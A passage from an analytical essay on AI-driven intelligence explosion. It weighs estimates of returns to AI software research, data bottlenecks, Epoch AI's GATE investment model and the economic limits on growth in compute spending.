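where p measures how much extra parallel labour helps. Its median is 0.3, so doubling the labour raises the pace by about 23%. The value of r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at a hard limit, somewhere between a millionfold and 10^16-fold better than at the start. Davidson and Houlden arrive at that limit by comparing AI training with human learning and then estimating how far human learning is from ideal. They call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

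Their starting value for r has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They reach the median in six steps.

| Step | r after this step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compare efficiency gains with researcher numbers in computer vision | 1.4 | Epoch AI's statistical estimate |
| Allow for models becoming more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Add fine-tuning, tools and similar gains | 4 | Judgement |
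| Stop the growth of compute for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| Remove gains that came from larger hardware | 1.7 | A slower rate of progress in an OpenAI study |
| Allow for easy improvements running out by 2030 | 1.2 | An assumed steady decline |

The cut in r from 4 to 3 for experimental compute looks small. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and compute equal weight, so if compute for experiments had grown as fast as the research workforce, half of past progress would be due to compute and r should fall to 2. The remaining steps would then reduce r to about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut on the grounds that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number has not grown. The median therefore depends on the same unsettled question about the size of experiments.

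In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress within one year in 57% of runs, and at least ten years in 18%. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate from software and compute together, which they assume contributed equally. Three years of progress therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement. Allowing for retraining barely changes the results. When they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation, the figures become 59% and 32%, partly because that version also uses more favourable values of r.

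Software progress doesn't have to keep accelerating to reach the three-year mark. If full automation made it six times faster and the pace then stayed constant, the laboratory would get there in exactly a year. About 60% of the initial speed-ups that Davidson and Houlden sample are larger than six, so the headline result depends heavily on the size of that initial speed-up. They chose a median of 8, deliberately below the 10 to 28 implied by surveys of AI researchers and the 15 given by a simple model. But with σ at 0.7, the value for manufacturing, even 900 times the labour would raise research effort less than fivefold. The ten-year result is harder to reach and generally requires both a high r and a distant limit.

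### Capability and efficiency

The models so far assume that enough weak researchers can match one brilliant researcher. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on them. Research needs all the tasks, so neglecting some of them slows research overall.

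If efficiency improves but capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. Let α be the share of tasks AI can do and L the number of human researchers. However cheap AI labour becomes, research output cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most about six times the output of the human researchers alone, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the supply of AI labour never grows. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower one sets the pace.

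Each has its own returns, which must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year on a fixed task, while laboratories' staff grows about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth comes from software and the rest from compute. Tadepalli then estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks to convert longer horizons into a share of work automated, and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still have to do. After adjusting for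 how much the remaining human tasks slow research, Tadepalli puts the capability returns at 3.45.

| | Central estimate | Median in simulation | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The simulation drew each input 200,000 times from a range of plausible values, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to span very patchy evidence. A more reliable finding is that efficiency is the likely obstacle of the two, as it had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

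Both estimates rest on weak evidence. The capability figure relies on 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours and at most 18.5, whereas real research projects can last months. The efficiency figure pools four estimates that differ more than tenfold. The lowest, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that don't depend on scale, and using it alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1. An explosion occurs in 85% of draws in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

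The most important limitation for the dispute about compute is that Tadepalli's model covers only inference compute, leaving out experimental compute and any training bottleneck. The 49% therefore describes whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if experiments and training runs never held it up. Simply counting experimental compute among the research inputs would raise the inputs' growth rate from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lower the efficiency returns to 0.8. The model also omits AI systems with better research judgement than any human, which could make an explosion more likely.

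### Data as a rival limit

Models also need data to learn from, and that could run short before compute does. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, is one of several sceptics in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He says AI research depends on skills people learn through experience and rarely write down, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing or running a computing cluster the size of a small city. A better learning algorithm can't learn from records that don't exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and further delays, adding several years in total.

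Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for training AI models, and already finds too few experts to design them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need vast numbers of expert demonstrations in every field they are meant to master.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers by separating the quantity of data from its quality and coverage. Quantity should matter least, because better software needs less data as well as less compute to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse data in many experiments. Improving quality is harder. Laboratories now do it by paying experts or having models rebuild software that people wrote, but once AI surpasses the best humans, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

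Gaps in training data become a problem when AI starts inventing its own methods. Today's models understand the transformer because they learned from millions of human-written articles and programs, but no such material would exist for a method that an AI invented last week. Forethought expects such problems to lengthen each step of improvement by a similar proportion, so if each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, it still will be. The author would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

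The constant proportion is an assumption, and the argument fails if good data becomes harder to produce at each new level. Forethought makes a stronger case that learning algorithms transfer better than trained models do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. That doesn't show that an algorithm developed on digital tasks will work in a hospital or a factory, where feedback is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. The two sides disagree less than they seem to on Reed's narrower point, because Forethought agrees that missing data could significantly delay the initial automation of AI research.

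The proposed remedies also use compute. An AI system that writes its own training examples has to think for longer to make them good, which takes up chips that could be running experiments. Forethought also concedes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some improvements work best in large training runs. That would halve r and could "very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", though Forethought classes it as a shortage of compute rather than data. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a cut of nearly that size, but it would leave little margin above 1 if the effect were larger.

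## The case that AI will attract a tenth of world output in investment

Employers around the world pay their workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all of that work, chip owners would be selling something employers already buy, and every year of delay would be expensive. Suppose an extra $12 trillion of spending, roughly a tenth of world output, brought full automation one year closer, and the gain from that year came to half the world's wage bill. That gain would be $25 trillion, about twice the spending, before counting any growth that followed. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, use the same wage figure to argue that huge upfront investments could make economic sense.

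Chips also differ from workers in that factories can make more of them. An economy might double its data centres in a few years, and once AI can do an engineer's job, that would be much like doubling the supply of engineers, which no economy can do that quickly. Chip factories take about two years to build, so anyone who waits for AI revenue before ordering will get the chips late. On this view, it is rational to spend a tenth of output on compute before AI earns much.

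### Epoch AI's model of the world economy

In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a model that quantifies this argument. In it, investment buys compute, compute automates work, and automation raises output, part of which buys more compute.

In the compute module, spending buys chips and pays for research that improves them. Better software makes every installed chip more useful, while better hardware helps only new purchases. About 30% of installed chips wear out or become obsolete each year. Under the default settings, research can eventually make hardware 100,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025, and software 10,000 times.

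The automation module divides compute between training better models and running existing ones. AI can initially do 10% of the economy's tasks. It can do all of them once a training run reaches 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better software, or about 60 billion times the largest run at the start. Models can also do harder tasks by thinking for longer, and under the default settings extra inference compute can replace up to about 300 times more training. Epoch AI's white paper measures AI labour in "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person. At 2025 efficiency, a digital worker needs a tenth of a cent's worth of chips for the easiest tasks and $1 million worth for the hardest.

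GATE's production module combines digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61, the same value that Tadepalli uses for AI research, so automating half of all tasks can again raise effective labour at most about sixfold. A sixfold increase would roughly triple output if ordinary capital stayed the same. Once AI can do every task, nothing in the default model keeps labour scarce.

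A single imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips and data centres, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, and picks the path that gives a typical household the most satisfaction over time, discounting the future by 5% a year.

With these choices, the model projects that compute investment may exceed a tenth of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Most of the money would go in before AI produces much of value. The default settings immediately assign 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. Three months later Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, gave the default as 24%, or $25 trillion for 2025. That is more than 100 times the $200 billion that the white paper uses for actual spending in 2024.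 In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says such results depend on the assumptions and warns that the exact quantities are unreliable.

### Where the figures come from

The most important assumption is probably that enough compute will automate every task. The planner takes this as certain, so there is no risk of spending $20 trillion and failing to achieve automation. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and the robots that AI would need for physical work. In the model, software can improve only 10,000-fold, so better algorithms cannot achieve full automation on their own and the planner has to buy many more chips.

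The figures also depend on how willing the planner is to give up consumption now for a richer future. In GATE, an extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to a household that consumes c, with η (eta) set to 1.45. If AI makes people ten times richer, an extra dollar will be worth 1/28 as much to them as it is today. If η were 3, it would be worth 1/1,000 as much, and investment would need far higher returns to be worthwhile. The model accepts values of η from 1 to 6. Epoch AI based its default on studies of how households save in ordinary times, which provide little evidence of how people would weigh a tenfold rise in income.

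GATE does make rapid expansion expensive. Companies that want more chips than the supply chain can comfortably provide have to pay for scarce equipment and new factories, which economists call adjustment costs. Let g be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. At the default settings, the cost of that compute, relative to its price without any friction, is

[(1 + 2g)^4 − 1] / 8g

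| Compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost relative to the frictionless price |
|---|---|
| 30% (just enough to replace losses) | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

When expansion is very fast, the planner has to spend about 16 times as much to double the compute it adds in a year, so a quarter of world output would buy far less compute than the sum suggests. The 20% and 24% figures already include these costs, which could raise or lower total spending. They discourage investment because each dollar buys less, but they also encourage investing early because a steady build-up costs less than a rush.

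GATE's costs for expanding compute quickly look too steep for the recent past. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In GATE, growth at that rate would multiply the price of compute by about 20. Companies have in fact been paying roughly twice the price of the chips, with the extra covering buildings, power and networking. But AI has grown partly by taking over existing factory capacity, and in 2024 it still used only 5–10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. GATE's costs may become more realistic once there is no more existing capacity to take over.

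Investor uncertainty has a clearer effect. Potlogea and Ho ran a version in which the planner saw equal chances that automation would stall at 30% of tasks or reach all of them. They also cut the apparent returns to research to a tenth, to represent benefits that go to competitors. Together, the two changes lowered first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Cutting the research returns alone barely changed investment.

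This test was mild because even its bad outcome is very good. In the default simulations, economic growth may exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. An investor who feared that AI might stall near GATE's starting level of 10% of tasks automated would have much more reason to hold back.

### From a planner to companies and governments

Real economies have no planner choosing investment, as GATE does. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that competing firms would make the same investments as the planner if markets were sufficiently complete, except where the benefits of research spill over to others. In complete markets, people can trade and insure against every future outcome. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody will sell an AI company insurance against models no longer improving or a future government taxing away its profits.

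A planner also counts all benefits to households, while a company counts only what its customers pay. If several companies offered equally good digital workers, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them. Households would gain enormously, but the companies might never recover their training costs. GATE's adjustment for research spillovers captures only part of this problem, because it lowers the apparent return on research but does not directly change the return on chips. The adjustment's small effect is therefore weak evidence that private companies would invest nearly as much as the planner.

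Competition could also raise investment. Golub notes that in winner-take-all markets, firms may spend too much early on to secure monopoly profits. He adds that AI companies don't bear all the risks they create, so it isn't obvious that they do less research than would be best for society. A race could push companies to invest more than a cautious planner would, though each would still have to raise the money.

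Governments can tax and borrow without waiting for AI revenue, but they have rarely spent on this scale outside wartime. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, collects some precedents. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4% of American GDP. Private investors put about 40% of a year's GDP into British railways between 1841 and 1850, an average of 4% a year. During the Second World War, the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP. China has invested over 40% of its GDP a year for two decades, but that covers all investment, including housing, roads and factories.

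Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real investors spend so much less than the model's planner, including fear of regulation, doubts about automating physical work, and conformism. They can't identify the main reason, and they take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap seems at least as good a reason to doubt the model, whose default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 they themselves consider extremely unlikely.

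Some of GATE's omissions could instead make its investment forecasts too low. Greenblatt, another of its reviewers, objects that the model in effect ignores AI that is faster or cleverer than people, which would make compute more valuable. He also notes that it doesn't separate compute for research experiments from other compute, so it can't be used to tell whether a shortage of experiments would hold AI back. Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over a decade.

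### How AI could pay for its own chips

Investment could also approach a tenth of output without anyone betting that much on full automation in advance. If revenue from each generation of models were enough to pay for a larger one, spending could climb step by step.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop and the software loop together produce self-sustaining acceleration. Let e(X, Z) be the elasticity of X with respect to Z. Capability is C, algorithmic efficiency is A, and Ȧ is short for dA/dt. Y is output, T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the inference compute used for research. The condition is that three terms add up to more than 1:

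e(Ȧ, C) · e(C, A) / [1 − e(Ȧ, A)]

+ e(Y, C) · [e(C, T) + e(C, D)]

+ e(Y, C) · e(C, A) · [e(Ȧ, E) + e(Ȧ, K)] / [1 − e(Ȧ, A)] > 1

The first term represents the software loop. Dividing by 1 − e(Ȧ, A) accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. In Jones's equation, the whole term equals r × η, where η is again the response of research effort.

The second term covers money spent on training. More capable models raise output, which pays for more training compute and data, and those make the next models more capable even if algorithms don't improve.

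The third term covers research spending. Higher output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms, and better algorithms raise capability and output again. A shortage of compute for experiments weakens the first term, but research spending can ease that shortage by paying for more chips.

Both economic terms contain e(Y, C), the response of output to capability, so they are zero if AI improves only at AI research. The condition also assumes that spending on compute and data rises in proportion to output. Finally, it assumes that neither the direct effect of A on its own improvement nor the second term could sustain an acceleration alone.

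To illustrate how much the money could matter with invented numbers, suppose the software loop contributes 0.6, less than the 1 needed. Suppose also that 1% more training compute makes models 1% more capable, that extra data adds nothing, and that the third term is half of e(Y, C). The total is then 0.6 + 1.5 × e(Y, C), which exceeds 1 if a 1% rise in capability raises output by more than about 0.27%.

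That effect would be very large for a whole economy, but perhaps ordinary for a single company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Y can stand for one AI firm's revenue as well as for GDP. A company whose revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion can double its compute budget while adding at most 0.03% to American GDP. That growth would hardly show in national statistics, even if the company's models were improving faster every year. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI firms already benefit from this effect.

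The company-level loop works best while a firm can buy more chips without driving up their price, but rivals with growing revenue all want the same chips. A firm may also win its customers from another AI company, which leaves the industry as a whole with no more to spend. To pay for $12.6 trillion of compute a year out of revenue, AI companies would have to take in at least a quarter of what the world now pays its workers, and GDP would almost certainly grow as that happened. The loop is also slower than the software loop, because customers have to adopt a model and builders have to finish the data centres before revenue can add compute.

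Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to many fields of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Advances in one field can help another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher output finances more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. To test this, they build a matrix of elasticities, each measuring how much faster one input grows when the stock of another rises by one percent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies a change, exceeds 1.

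In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the useful result is that modest automation elsewhere can add a lot to the effect of automating software research. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough, which is a demanding condition.

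Two recent papers give reasons to be careful with such results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard growth models assume each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up research by the same proportion, however many there already are. Real projects can be divided into only so many useful pieces, so adding more AI researchers might eventually stop helping. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links, the tasks that improve slowly while others improve quickly, can limit a growth explosion. Either effect would leave less new output to spend on chips.

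### Forecasts with dates attached

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is the best-known attempt to forecast the growth of AI investment year by year. He expected the largest training clusters to grow about threefold a year and total AI investment to double each year.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's forecast of yearly AI investment | Approximate share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 0.1% |
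| 2026 | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 5% |

The forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's white paper uses a figure of $200 billion for 2024, at the top of the forecast range of $100–200 billion. For 2026, the largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure plans alone exceed the forecast $500 billion, though some of that money pays for ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reported in June 2026 that the boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP.

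His argument was a version of the economic feedback loop, in which companies would keep increasing their chip orders as long as the previous round paid off. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months, and he extrapolated that pace to suggest that a company such as Google or Microsoft might earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He called the extrapolation very naive. It applied the growth rate of a small business with one hit product to sales fifty times larger.

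Early success is also weak evidence for the later rows of the table. A few very profitable companies can provide most of a $500 billion investment, which is less than half a percent of world output. The $8 trillion for 2030 is 16 times as much, and Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips would need as much electricity as the United States produced in 2024. He thought power would probably be the biggest constraint on supply, but that American natural gas could overcome it.

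Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a similar path, with the industry spending multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. He knows what his own company plans to buy, but he also benefits if investors believe that demand will keep growing. Three trillion dollars would be about 2% of world output then, far below GATE's figures. On Aschenbrenner's path, one more doubling after 2030 would bring investment to $16 trillion in 2031, almost exactly a tenth of the IMF's projection for world output that year.

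## The case that the economy will limit the growth of compute

If AI investment kept doubling every year on Aschenbrenner's path, it would exceed world output in 2035, so spending has to slow before then. People who expect the economy to limit compute think this slowdown will matter a great deal, because compute has grown several-fold a year largely by taking a rising share of output. Once that share stops rising, as it eventually must, companies can increase their purchases of compute only as fast as the economy grows and chips get cheaper.

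### How much of the growth came from spending

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance grew about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, while hardware costs doubled every year. Measured in logarithms, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of that growth in performance and cheaper computing for the rest. Epoch AI (2026) reports a similar split for frontier language models, whose training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5-fold.

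Rising spending explains somewhat less of the growth in the world's total AI computing power than of the growth in the largest training systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. These figures imply that spending grew roughly 1.7-fold a year and accounts for a little over half of the growth. An end to rising budgets would therefore slow growth in the largest training systems more than growth in the world total.

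### When the share stops rising

If AI spending grows by a factor of m each year relative to GDP, the number of years before it reaches a ceiling is

ln(ceiling share / present share) / ln(m)

It is reasonable to assume that the present share for the United States is 2.5% of GDP. Epoch AI puts investment in AI infrastructure at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that worldwide AI investment will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP but less than 1% of world output.

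| Present share | Yearly growth relative to GDP | Years to reach 5% | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.5-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.5% | 2-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8% (roughly the world share) | 1.5-fold | 4.5 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.8% (roughly the world share) | 2-fold | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The exact ceiling matters little, because raising it from 10% to 20% of GDP leaves room for only one more doubling, which takes 1.7 years at the slower pace and one year at the faster. Even if data centres could take up all of GDP, a share that started at 2.5% and grew 1.5-fold a year would reach 100% in about nine years.

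Suppose the share then stays constant, GDP grows 3% a year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. Purchases of new compute would grow about 1.44-fold a year (1.03 × 1.4). They have recently grown 2.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's latest estimate, or 3.3-fold on the earlier one that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A tenfold increase in yearly purchases would take more than six years, compared with two to two and a half years at the recent rates.

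Growth in the total stock of compute would slow more gently, because each year's purchases would still be large compared with the chips already installed. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year and no chips wore out, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year after the ceiling, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. The share would probably also level off gradually, so the slowdown would start earlier and be less abrupt.

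Some forecasters expect data-centre spending to level off well below a tenth of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh in which the build-out averages 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. By comparison, if spending started at 2.5% of GDP and that share grew 1.5-fold a year, it would average about 15% over eight years.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

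Vladimir Nesov, a writer on the forum LessWrong, applied this reasoning to the systems that train individual frontier models in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Nesov expected its data centre in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That would multiply the computing power by about 160 in four years, or by 3.55 each year.

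The cost of AI training systems was rising by a factor of about 2.35 a year, from $4–5 billion for the 2024 systems to $22–28 billion for Abilene. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI becomes much more capable first. A shorter version in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gives $150 billion and $900 billion for the same years, and suggests that companies might have to pool their resources to go further.

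If budgets stop growing after 2028, growth in compute will slow to 1.4-fold a year, because it will come only from cheaper computing. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Nesov thinks the second increase would also achieve less, because natural text for training would have run out.

The projection assumes that AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, that budgets then stay flat, and that chips keep improving at their historical rate. The first assumption looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Nesov also suspected that training models to reason might mostly draw out abilities they already had. But the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities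 index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the case for a slowdown now depends more on limited budgets than on doubts about the training method.

Nesov's limit is on what one company can raise, not on what an economy can afford. A $770 billion system would cost only about 2.3% of this year's US GDP. Several companies would each want one, but growth in the largest systems could still slow long before total spending reached a tenth of GDP. It could slow even sooner if sales disappoint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may then cut investment sharply, leaving progress more dependent on better algorithms.

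Commenters on Nesov's post mostly accepted the slowdown but questioned its timing and size. One expected AI progress to lag behind compute, because laboratories take time to learn how to use larger systems and to exhaust the ideas they can test on the chips they have. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter expected no obvious slowdown in progress until 2031 or 2032. The commenter also guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding chips and staff.

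Another commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and computing power per unit of chip area grew 1.2-fold, compute would grow 1.56-fold a year, somewhat faster than Nesov's 1.4. Nesov then accepted that budgets might keep growing a little and moved the end of the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to about 2045, a modest change for such a long slowdown. Physical delays could also slow the growth of compute before money does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that they would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

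### Running out of GDP

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, addresses the economy-wide version of this argument in "Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines", which was still forthcoming in September 2026. That month, Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, listed the argument among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. In their summary, productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research.

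The economic feedback loop works only if output responds strongly and soon enough to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence that it does. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If GDP rose by that much and spending kept growing 1.5-fold a year, spending would reach the ceiling about a week later than it would without the extra output.

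The executives may well be too pessimistic, since they are judging a technology that changes every few months. But Halperin's argument could hold even if AI is very useful. AI could add trillions of dollars to the economy and still not pay for exponential growth in compute, if each gain in capability cost several times as much as the last and raised output by only a few percent.

### Leading laboratories could take a larger share

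A laboratory trying to automate its own research can get more compute even if the world total grows slowly, by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20–30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The share is probably still below half when the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. Other developers, ordinary cloud customers and systems that recommend posts and advertisements use much of the rest.

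Epoch AI illustrates how long this room for growth might last. In its example, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects faster consolidation. In an August 2026 interview titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he argues that the two companies earn more from each chip and can therefore outbid everyone else.

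The room would disappear faster once growth in the world total slowed. If the leading companies still had only 20% when spending reached its ceiling, they could keep quadrupling their compute for a little under two years before they had all of it. If they already had half, they would have less than a year. They would also have to pay more to outbid other users, and Epoch AI reports that the rental price of AI chips rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. A laboratory could instead move chips from customers to research, but it would lose some of the revenue that pays for them.

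### Chips could get cheaper faster

Nesov's 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance may be a little low. Epoch AI estimates a 1.49-fold yearly gain for the chips that companies bought, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. If spending stayed at a constant share of GDP and GDP grew 3% a year, that range would let purchases of compute grow 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold. Price-performance barely improved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an estimate from a short period could easily be too high or too low.

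A fall in chipmakers' profit margins could provide a one-off gain in compute per dollar. One of Nesov's commenters estimated that data centres using Nvidia chips would cost 30–60% less if most of Nvidia's margin disappeared. Each dollar would then buy about 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute, equal to five months to a year of growth at the recent rate. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would take less than three years off his 22-year slowdown.

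The improvements in price-performance that were supposed to make up for a ceiling on spending could also slow after spending levels off. Another commenter pointed out that chipmakers finance research largely from sales, so flat sales might leave them unable to keep increasing their research budgets.

### AI could raise GDP itself

Faster economic growth would make a tenth of GDP a larger sum. Suppose AI spending starts at 2.5% of GDP and grows about 55% a year. If the economy grows 3% a year, AI spending's share of GDP grows about 1.5-fold annually. With faster GDP growth, spending would take longer to reach the ceiling of a tenth of GDP, and purchases could grow faster after that.

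| GDP growth per year | Years until spending reaches 10% | Growth in compute purchases afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4 | 1.44-fold |
| 5% | 3.6 | 1.47-fold |
| 10% | 4.1 | 1.54-fold |
| 20% | 5.5 | 1.68-fold |
| 30% | 8.0 | 1.82-fold |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but expect it to affect GDP only after long and variable lags. Growth of 5% would postpone the ceiling by about two months.

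Wachter and Wachter (2026) are more optimistic. They infer future growth from how much companies are investing in AI. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and they expect long-run growth of about 7% a year. The extra output by 2030 would postpone the ceiling by between a month and a year. This evidence is partly circular, though, because they infer growth from the spending, and whether growth will justify the spending is in dispute.

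AI that could do most human work might make the economy grow much faster, as it does in GATE. That growth would have to come early, while companies could still finance larger data centres by increasing the share of output spent on them. Once that share stopped rising, with chips improving 49% a year, GDP would need to grow about 68% a year for compute purchases to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently. Even the 23% growth that GATE forecasts for 2027 would let purchases grow only about 1.8-fold.

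## How close current spending is to a tenth of GDP

Published estimates of AI investment in 2026 range from 1.4% to a little over 3% of American GDP. They differ in which spending they count, in which places, and in which quarter, which matters because spending has grown so fast. A fair estimate for investment inside the United States by the autumn of 2026 is a little over 2% of GDP, so reaching a tenth of GDP would take between four and five times as much. Worldwide, investment is about 0.8% of GDP, and reaching a tenth would take about twelve times as much.

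### Why published shares differ

The lowest estimate is Epoch AI's figure of 1.4% of GDP for the first quarter, which covers data centres, hardware and networking inside the United States. Epoch AI takes construction spending from a Census Bureau survey and estimates networking from market research and company accounts. Server spending is harder to measure because official statistics combine servers with office computers. Epoch AI therefore extends the 2015–2022 trend in business spending on computers and attributes everything above it to AI. The result closely tracks imports of AI chips and Nvidia's American sales, which supports the estimate, but it would be too low if companies were cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI. The share was 0.7% before it doubled, so the boom has added about half of the 1.4%.

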